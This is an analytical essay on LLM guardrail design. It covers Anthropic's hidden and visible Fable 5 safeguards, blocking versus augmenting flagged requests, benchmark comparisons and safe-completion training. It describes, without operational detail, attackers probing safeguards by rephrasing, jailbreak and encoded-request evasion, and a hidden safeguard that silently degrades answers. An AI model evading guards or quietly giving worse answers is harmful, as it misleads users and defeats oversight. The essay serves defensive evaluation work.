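Anthropic defended its first choice, a hidden safeguard, by arguing that users can probe a visible one, a defence thezvi also quotes. An attacker learns from each notice that a wording has failed, and can keep changing it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier has to flag many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because the attacker gets no such signal. Anthropic had chosen it to release the model quickly with very few false positives, and warned that the visible version would produce more.

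This is a trade-off, but hiding a safeguard probably slows attackers without stopping them. A rival laboratory can run the code it receives, or compare Fable 5's answers with those of Opus 4.8. Students and small research groups may not have the time or money for these checks, so they could be deceived the longest, even though Anthropic wasn't worried about them.

The size of the trade-off is also unclear. Anthropic gave a traffic estimate for the hidden safeguard, but the revised card has none for the visible one, so readers can't work out how many extra flags the change caused.

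### The case against

When a system hides a change to a request, it is hard for users to tell whether the change caused a poor answer. thezvi accepts Anthropic's reasoning about false positives but thinks the policy was a serious mistake, because far more people would worry about the safeguard than would trigger it. thezvi thinks openly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive.

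Some users would have had good reason to worry. Suppose that 5% of Fable 5's ordinary answers about machine learning are poor, and that every altered answer is poor. The chance that a poor answer is an altered one is then

for a customer with 0.03% of requests altered: 0.0003 ÷ (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.05) = 0.6%

for a customer with 30% of requests altered: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 90%

The first customer can ignore the possibility, while the second should suspect almost every poor answer. Without notices, neither knows which customer it is.

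Evaluation has the same problem. Understanding AI reports that critics feared academic researchers would be unable to benchmark the model. With hidden weakening, a score on machine-learning tasks would have mixed normal and weakened answers in unknown proportions. If fallbacks are visible, a tester can count them and report the count with the score.

thezvi also points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, largely through training. But the effects of training are present whenever anyone uses or tests the model. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have changed the model only for selected requests, so a customer couldn't rely on someone else's test of it.

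Other critics objected to the restriction itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why AI research didn't get the same visible downgrade as biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the policy looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

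Howard's objection still applies to visible fallback. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting such requests altogether. Lambert praised the quick reversal but thought it had not fully restored trust.

### Safety instructions and deliberately worse answers

Response steering and the first Fable 5 safeguard have the same basic design but are meant to produce different answers. Willison believed the Fable 5 safeguard was the first silent intervention Anthropic had announced, but response steering was arguably an earlier one, since Anthropic could add instructions to the system prompt and its post did not mention notifying users.

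When response steering adds instructions to a malware request, the model should refuse or answer safely, and the user can usually recognise either. The hidden Fable 5 safeguard was meant to produce an answer that seemed normal but was less useful than the model could have made it. A mistaken flag under response steering might cause a needless refusal. Under the Fable 5 safeguard, it might lead a programmer to spend a week on bad advice, or to abandon a good idea because the model's version of it didn't work.

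As with fallback, the two usual measures would not show this loss of quality. A safeguard could worsen the answer to every request it changed and still have a false refusal rate of zero. To detect the loss, a deployer would have to compare the quality of answers to the same requests with the safeguard on and off.

The distinction isn't always clear, because a safety instruction can also make a model leave out details without telling the user. The deployer can reduce this problem by instructing the model to disclose when an answer is incomplete. Fallback lowers quality too, but a user who sees the notice can trust the answer less or ask elsewhere.

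### The cost of visible fallback

At launch, Anthropic said the visible safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the 0.03% estimate, which was a share of traffic, because a session may contain many requests and is counted if any one of them is flagged. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

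The 5% figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate either. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the flags were correct, but it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The day after launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a downgrade. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal response.

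Programmers may see far more fallbacks than the average user. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done through a command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback, and Opus 4.8 then handled the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so the fallbacks may have removed most of its advantage over the older model. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, Fable 5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5 (80% and 80.3%).

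Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened the filters. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier added when the model returned on 1 July. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the block may disrupt ordinary programmers' work while doing little to hinder attackers.

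The biology filter became less strict after Anthropic rewrote the rules behind it and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Flagged requests now go to a newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic also checked that the filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive boundary.

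In September's Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the block on the same risky cybersecurity exchanges but began to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities.

### What a deployer has to decide

Suppose the company with the programming assistant runs it on Fable 5, and the cybersecurity classifier wrongly flags "How do I kill a Python process?" By default, the company's software receives a block and a reason, but the user sees only what the company chooses to show. If the company has opted in to fallback, Opus can explain the command, and the company decides whether to tell the user about the switch.

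A notice with each altered answer lets users judge that answer, but it also gives attackers the signal that Anthropic was worried about. A general statement in the terms of service tells attackers less, but users can't be sure whether a particular answer was changed. For a coding tool, a notice with each answer seems better because users act on the output, and a silent change could waste hours of their time. The company can deal with probing separately by looking for accounts that trigger many flags in a row.

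The notice should also give a reason. A broad category such as "cybersecurity" is enough for an honest user to rephrase the question or add context, and it reveals much less than the classifier's score or the words that raised the score.

Appeals let users correct mistakes and show a company where its classifier goes wrong. Anthropic takes reports through a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button on fallbacks in its apps, and an appeal form for developers. When a safeguard is hidden, the company misses most of this information, because people rarely report a change they can't see. Even with notices, many users won't complain, so the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the false-positive rate, and staff should also check a random sample of flagged requests.

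For each flagged request, the company needs to log the score, the category, the classifier version, any text the software added and the model that answered. Without these records, nobody can reconstruct why a user got a particular reply. The requests may contain private code or personal details, so the company also has to limit who can read the log and for how long. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, records every time a person accesses it, and promises not to train new models on it.

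## Comparing the designs on the same requests

A deployer with a classifier still has to choose whether to block flagged requests or add instructions to them. Both designs can use the same classifier at the same threshold, so the difference between them depends entirely on how the main model handles flagged requests.

### Error rates for each design

As before, R is the classifier's recall and F is its false-positive rate. Four more rates describe the main model, and they replace the letters a, b, c and d in the earlier algebra:

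- h₀ is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer with no guardrail
- hₐ is that share once the software has added safety instructions
- r₀ is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses with no guardrail
- rₐ is that share once the software has added safety instructions

| Design | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | h₀ | r₀ |
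| Block flagged requests | (1 − R) × h₀ | F + (1 − F) × r₀ |
| Augment flagged requests | R × hₐ + (1 − R) × h₀ | F × rₐ + (1 − F) × r₀ |

Subtracting one row from the other shows that, with the same classifier and threshold, augmenting lets through R × hₐ more harm than blocking and makes F × (1 − rₐ) fewer false refusals. Neither quantity can be negative, so augmenting never lets through less harm or refuses more harmless requests than blocking. If a paper reports that an augmenting system beats a blocking one on both measures, the two systems must also differ in some other way, such as the classifier or the threshold.

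### An invented example

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless requests. On its own, the main model answers 20% of the harmful requests and refuses 2% of the harmless ones. The classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With safety instructions added, the model answers 4% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones.

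Blocking gives

harmful answers = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20

false refusals = 99,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 2,950

Augmenting gives

harmful answers = 1,000 × (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 56

false refusals = 99,000 × (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 2,257

The next table adds a fixed safety prompt and a lower classifier threshold. With the prompt, the model answers 8% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. At the lower threshold, the classifier catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 3% of harmless ones.

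| Design | Harmful answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 200 | 1,980 |
| Fixed safety prompt | 80 | 4,950 |
| Block | 20 | 2,950 |
| Augment | 56 | 2,257 |
| Block, lower threshold | 4 | 4,891 |
| Augment, lower threshold | 43 | 2,812 |
| Block above the higher threshold, augment between the two | 7 | 3,505 |

The fixed prompt does badly here because it affects all 99,000 harmless requests, while the classifier at its higher threshold affects only 990. A fixed prompt could do better with real numbers, but it would have to keep false refusals below about 2.3% to match the pipeline.

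Switching from blocking to augmenting produces 36 more harmful answers and avoids 693 false refusals, or about 19 for each extra harmful answer. Blocking is the better choice if one harmful answer is worse than 19 false refusals. That is surely true of help with a weapon, but may not be true of help with spam. The ratio depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 100 of the 100,000 requests were harmful, augmenting would avoid about 194 false refusals for each extra harmful answer.

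Since a false flag costs less under augmentation, the deployer can afford a lower threshold. That reduces harmful answers from 56 to 43, still more than twice as many as blocking allowed at the higher threshold. Even a classifier that caught everything would leave 40, because the model answers 4% of harmful requests despite the instructions. Lowering the threshold can bring augmentation down to blocking's original level of harm only if

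hₐ < (1 − R) × h₀

which is 2% in this example. Better instructions, or a main model that follows them more reliably, would help more than a lower threshold.

The lower-threshold rows use the same hₐ and rₐ for the newly flagged requests. These requests are likely to be less clear-cut, so the real rates could differ.

### Blocking high scores and augmenting middling ones

The last row of the table combines both actions, and a cost calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the probability that a request with a given score is harmful, M the cost of a harmful answer and W the cost of a false refusal. The expected costs are

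pass: p × h₀ × M + (1 − p) × r₀ × W

augment: p × hₐ × M + (1 − p) × rₐ × W

block: (1 − p) × W

Augmenting is cheaper than passing the request through unchanged when the odds of harm, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed

(rₐ − r₀) ÷ (h₀ − hₐ) × W ÷ M

and blocking is cheaper than augmenting when the odds exceed

(1 − rₐ) ÷ hₐ × W ÷ M

If we use the invented rates and treat a harmful answer as 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the two cut-offs are odds of 0.0175 and 0.175. The service should leave a request alone if its probability of harm is below 1.7%, add instructions between 1.7% and 15%, and block above that. If "How do I kill a Python process?" scores between the two cut-offs, the user will probably still get an answer.

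The middle band exists only if the first cut-off is below the second, which simplifies to

hₐ ÷ h₀ < (1 − rₐ) ÷ (1 − r₀)

To be useful, the instructions must leave a smaller fraction of the harmful answers than of the harmless ones. In the example, they leave 20% of the harmful answers and 71% of the harmless ones. If they suppressed both equally, some mixture of passing and blocking requests would do at least as well.

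Guard scores are often poor estimates of probability, so in practice a deployer would choose the two thresholds by trying different pairs on test data.

*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that gives each request one of four labels. The system rejects "completely harmful" requests, and the guard rewrites "borderline harmful" ones to remove the harmful part while keeping any legitimate aim. The guard can also reword requests in the two harmless classes for clarity, though a deployer can switch this off. InGuard, Alibaba's system for image generators, similarly blocks some requests and alters others.

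### When the classifier and the model fail together

The formulas use h₀ for missed requests, which assumes that the main model answers these as often as any other harmful request. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak guardrails, reports results that can test this assumption. In one test, Llama 3 8B received 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and gave 78 harmful answers without a guardrail. Llama Guard let 563 of them through. If Llama Guard's misses were unrelated to the main model's failures, those 563 prompts should have produced about 44 harmful answers, but they produced 62.

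Assuming the model behaved the same way in both runs, it answered 11% of the prompts that Llama Guard missed and would have answered only about 4% of those that Llama Guard blocked. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The classifier was mostly blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

Suppose the same thing happens in the invented example, and the model answers 60% of the 100 missed requests instead of 20%. Blocking still leaves fewer harmful answers than augmenting, 60 against 96, because both designs miss the same requests. But the fixed safety prompt, if it still leaves 80, would then do better than augmenting, because it also applies to the requests that the classifier misses. An attacker who searches for such requests would make this worse.

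### Published results side by side

The table below brings together results for the main designs. Only rows from the same test can be compared with one another.

| Test | Design | Main model | Harmful requests answered, without → with | Harmless requests refused or flagged, without → with | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manczak and colleagues | Fixed prompt (self-reminder) | Mixtral 8x22B | 39.2% → 15.3% of 1,741 harmful prompts | 0.8% → 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts | A few more sentences of input |
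| Manczak and colleagues | Augment (PrimeGuard) | Mixtral 8x22B | 39.2% → 3.0%, same prompts | 0.8% → 0%, same prompts | A second call to a full-sized model |
| Obidov and colleagues | Trained text prefix (Prompt Adversarial Tuning) | Llama 3 8B | 6.8% → 5.7%, average of nine types of request | 5.5% → 24.2% of 500 that look harmful | 15 tokens of input |
| Obidov and colleagues | Soft prompt (DRO) | Llama 3 8B | 6.8% → 1.6%, same types | 5.5% → 7.6%, same requests | Extra vectors in the input |
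| Obidov and colleagues | Dynamic vector | Llama 3 8B | 6.8% → 0.8%, same types | 5.5% → 2.2%, same requests | A small network; little delay |
| *SoK* | Block (Llama Guard) | Llama 3 8B | 23.7% → 22.7%, average of nine attacks | Flags about 5% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts | Negligible delay |
| *SoK* | Block (WildGuard) | Llama 3 8B | 23.7% → 14.3%, same attacks | Flags about 12%, same prompts | About half a second or less |
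| *SoK* | Block (GuardReasoner) | Llama 3 8B | 23.7% → 13.5%, same attacks | Flags about 10%, same prompts | Long delay, most memory |
| Sharma and colleagues | Block (Constitutional Classifiers, input and output) | Claude | 86% → 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks | 0.38 points more of real traffic | 23.7% more computing |
| Ren and colleagues | Augment (SHIELD) | LLaVA 1.5 | 68% → 56%, five collections of 100 | Not tested | 1.2 to 2.7 seconds |
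| Huang and colleagues | Augment (GuardAdvisor) | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Not tested | Not tested | 2% to 10% longer |
| Shen and colleagues | Block or rewrite (IntentionReasoner 7B) | None | 1.2% missed or rewritten unsafely, six benchmarks | 0% blocked outright, same benchmarks | The guard writes out its reasoning |
| *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* | Classifier alone | None | Misses 4.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts | Flags 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts | Not comparable |

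*SoK* reports the highest false-positive rate on OR-Bench as 22.1%. The other OR-Bench rates are calculated from its normalised scores, assuming the lowest rate was zero. The 4.5% in the last row is calculated from the guard's F1 of 95.26 and its 4.0% false-positive rate.

Manczak and colleagues tested the fixed prompt and PrimeGuard on the same requests but did not compare them with a blocking system. PrimeGuard's advantage on false refusals disappeared on Mistral 7B. *SoK* surveys PrimeGuard but does not benchmark it.

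Obidov and colleagues and *SoK* both tested Llama 3 8B without a guardrail, and it gave harmful answers to 6.8% and 23.7% of requests, respectively. Differences in the attacks and judges therefore affect the results more than most differences between guardrails. One attack in *SoK*, which adapts over several turns of conversation, raises the averages considerably because it succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of the three guards in the table. Without that attack, WildGuard cuts the average from 15.2% to 4.1%, a much better result than the table suggests.

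A combined score can also hide important differences. *SoK* ranks guardrails by an equally weighted average of five normalised measures, including delay and graphics memory. Prompt Guard comes first, although it lets about 60% of attacks reach the model. GuardReasoner comes last, although it had the lowest attack success rate when it checked requests. A deployer with plenty of memory would have little reason to follow that ranking.

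The result for IntentionReasoner looks almost perfect because Shen and colleagues counted errors differently for different systems. For an ordinary guard, any wrong flag on a harmless request counted as a false refusal. For IntentionReasoner, only a "completely harmful" label counted, so a needless rewrite of a harmless request didn't add to the error rate, even though it might change what the user asked for. Shen and colleagues also used the training sets that accompany four of the six test sets, and they used WildGuard to judge the rewrites in both training and testing.

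Different papers can report opposite weaknesses for the same classifier. *Safety-Flag* reports that Llama Guard 3 misses 34.5% of harmful items and flags 4.8% of harmless ones, and Shen and colleagues report 37.1% and 7.2%. But Huang and colleagues report that it misses 3.9% and flags 42.9%. Their test may be very unusual, or they may have swapped the two columns for the Llama Guard models. A deployer who read only one of these papers could choose the wrong classifier.

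Results can also depend on what the evaluator lets the guard read. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard with two models that accept text and images, using harmful requests encoded in a less recognisable form. When WildGuard read the encoded text, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests, and the main models refused another 34 to 44. When it read the original requests, which no deployed guard would have, it blocked 98. It blocked none of the requests in images because it reads only text.

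The title gives WildGuard's share of all refusals in each of the three settings. Reporting only the total would credit the guard with the model's refusals as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that this share doesn't measure the harm the guard prevents, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring the harm prevented requires a run without the guard.

### Tuning the prompt and the filter together

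Most papers fix the safety prompt and test filters, or fix the filters and test prompts. In December 2025, Abdulkadir tuned both together for Mistral 7B, testing all 48 combinations of prompt snippets and filter settings on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. Abdulkadir then ran an automated search of 24 trials using only 10 requests from each set, and retested the best five combinations on all 50 from each set.

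According to Abdulkadir, the search took about an eighth as long as the full grid and found combinations about as good as the grid's best. But 24 trials can cover half of the 48 combinations, and 24 combinations chosen at random would include at least one of the best five 97.5% of the time. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the search would work on a larger problem.

A more serious flaw in the error rates is that the same classifier both filters the answers and judges them, each time reading the request together with the answer. The "mild" filter replaces every answer that scores 0.5 or more with a stock refusal, yet 88% to 90% of jailbreaks still count as successful with this filter on. If the judge also uses a cut-off of 0.5, all of these successes must be stock refusals that the classifier scored as harmful because of the request next to them.

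The figures for harmless requests are misleading in the other direction. With no snippets and no filter, the classifier judged 42% of these exchanges harmful. The mild filter would have replaced about that many answers with refusals. The study doesn't count refusals, so the reported fall in harmful-looking exchanges from 42% to 22% seems like an improvement.

The snippets on their own appear to do nothing against jailbreaks, which succeeded 96% to 100% of the time without a filter. But if the classifier scores stock refusals as harmful, it may also score the model's own refusals as harmful, so the snippets could have stopped jailbreaks that were counted as successes. Abdulkadir acknowledges the bias from using one classifier twice and the wide margins of error from testing only 50 requests.

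Tuning the prompt and the filter's threshold together is still sensible, because a prompt that makes the model refuse more leaves less for the filter to catch. The best threshold for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. The filter also took only about a tenth of a second, compared with roughly 7 to 9 seconds for the model to write its answer. To get useful results, a deployer would need a separate judge and a direct count of false refusals.

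### The missing comparison

A literature search found no test that compares blocking with adding instructions using the same classifier. *SafeSpec* (2026) compares its own method with a small guard that checks the finished answer and triggers a stock refusal. The stock refusals brought attack success close to zero but reduced helpfulness. This doesn't show what would have happened if the guard had changed the request instead.

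Huang and colleagues come closest, with a mathematical proof about systems that share one guard. One system blocks flagged requests, another blocks them and explains why, and a third passes them on with the explanation attached. For any request, they show that

risk with augmentation ≤ risk with blocking + β

where β is an upper limit on the chance that the main model gives an unsafe answer after the guard has labelled the request harmful. This is the R × hₐ term from the error formulas, with R at its maximum of 1 and hₐ at its worst.

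The comparison therefore depends on the size of β. Huang and colleagues argue that it is very small in practice because a specific explanation makes refusal more likely, but they don't measure it. SHIELD's vision models often gave harmful answers despite category-specific rules, which suggests that β can be large for a weak model.

They also propose forcing the model to begin a refusal whenever the guard flags a request. This reduces β to zero, so the system is provably exactly as safe as one that blocks flagged requests. But the system also refuses every harmless request that the guard flags by mistake, so the deployer loses the benefit of augmenting.

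A deployer could measure β on N flagged requests. The proof then allows for sampling error by adding

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2N)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 flagged requests and a δ of 5%, this adds 4.3 percentage points, more than the whole of hₐ in the invented example. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 18,400 requests. Huang and colleagues state the resulting guarantee for every individual request, which goes too far. An average over a sample can't limit the risk for one particular request, and attackers will look for the requests where the model is most likely to comply.

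The guard's own error rates had already been measured, so comparing the two designs would only have required running the main model on the flagged requests and counting its harmful answers and false refusals.

### Training the model to give safe partial answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training is an alternative to both blocking and augmenting that changes the main model itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. The new training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy.

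Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one is worded more suspiciously. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused that version and fully answered the other. An input classifier has the same problem because it also has to judge a user's purpose from the wording.

The developers first add the relevant safety policy to a request and have a model reason about the policy before answering. They then train the new model on the request without the policy, paired with that reasoning and answer. The new model can answer directly, give only general information, or refuse and suggest alternatives.

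In the second stage, the model tries different answers and receives the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a dangerously detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety. Its reward is 0.1. A bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness also earns 0.1, while a safe general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. Under the older compliance-or-refusal training, the model had little reason to look for that third answer.

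Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and kept it about the same on the rest. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing.

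In a separate check on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their judgments usefully support the automated ratings.

GPT-5 also did better than o3, but the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A binary attack success rate would not show this difference in severity, because a vague unsafe answer and a detailed one count equally.

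None of these tests included an input guardrail, so any conclusion about added instructions is an inference. A model trained on answers written with the policy in view has already learned much of what a general safety instruction would add. Suppose such training reduces h₀ in the invented example from 20% to 5%, while the other rates stay the same. Adding instructions to the 900 flagged harmful requests then prevents 9 harmful answers instead of 144, but still causes about 277 extra false refusals. The middle band also disappears, because the instructions now leave 80% of the harmful answers and only 71% of the harmless ones, so leaving a request alone or blocking it is always at least as good as adding instructions.

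Instructions could remain worthwhile if they also worked better on the new model. If hₐ were 1% instead of 4%, the middle band would return. Instructions can also supply information that training couldn't, such as the deployer's own rules or a warning that an account has triggered many flags in the past hour. General reminders to be safe seem most likely to become redundant.

Blocking also prevents the model from giving a safe partial answer, even when the classifier has correctly identified a risky subject. The formulas omit this loss because they count only false refusals. Blocking still protects against requests that the model would answer dangerously.

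### How to run a fair test

A deployer can compare most of the designs without running a separate experiment for each threshold. For each request, the deployer saves the classifier's score and three answers from the main model: one with no added text, one with the fixed safety prompt, and one with the pipeline's instructions. The deployer can then calculate what blocking, augmenting or a mixture would have done at any threshold. If the fixed prompt and the pipeline use the same text, any difference between their results comes from which requests the classifier selects.

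This works when the instructions don't depend on the score. If they vary by category, the deployer should save the answer with the category the classifier assigned, even when that category is wrong.

The rest of the procedure could be:

1. Fix the main model, its version and its settings, and collect several answers to each request, since the same model may refuse once and comply the next time.
2. Assemble harmful requests of several kinds, both plain and disguised. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that many defences perform very differently against different styles of attack, so the results need a separate line for each.
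3. Give the classifier exactly what it would receive in service. If an attacker encodes a request or puts it in an image, the classifier must not get a plain-text copy.
4. Collect ordinary requests from the service, along with harmless ones that look harmful or resemble jailbreaks. Report these groups separately too.
5. Choose the thresholds and the wording on one set of requests, then measure the errors on another. Compare the designs at equal false-refusal rates as well as at the same threshold.
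6. Use a judge that isn't the classifier and doesn't know which design produced an answer. It should rate the severity of harmful answers and the usefulness of safe ones, and people should check a sample.
7. Count the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals.
8. Give an adaptive attacker the same number of attempts and the same information against each design, since saved answers can't show how an attacker would adjust.
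9. Record the delay and computing cost for harmless requests, which make up most of the traffic.

Blocking and augmenting at the same threshold differ only on flagged requests, so those need the most careful reading. Estimating an hₐ of about 4% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 flagged harmful requests, and estimating an rₐ of about 30% to within five points takes about 320 flagged harmless ones. A classifier that flags 1% of ordinary requests has to screen about 32,000 to find those 320. Screening takes little compute, and the main model has to answer only the flagged requests and a random sample of the others.

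The test should include at least one model trained to give safe partial answers and one trained mainly to refuse. If the instructions help only the second, the deployer may gain more by changing models than by improving the guardrail.
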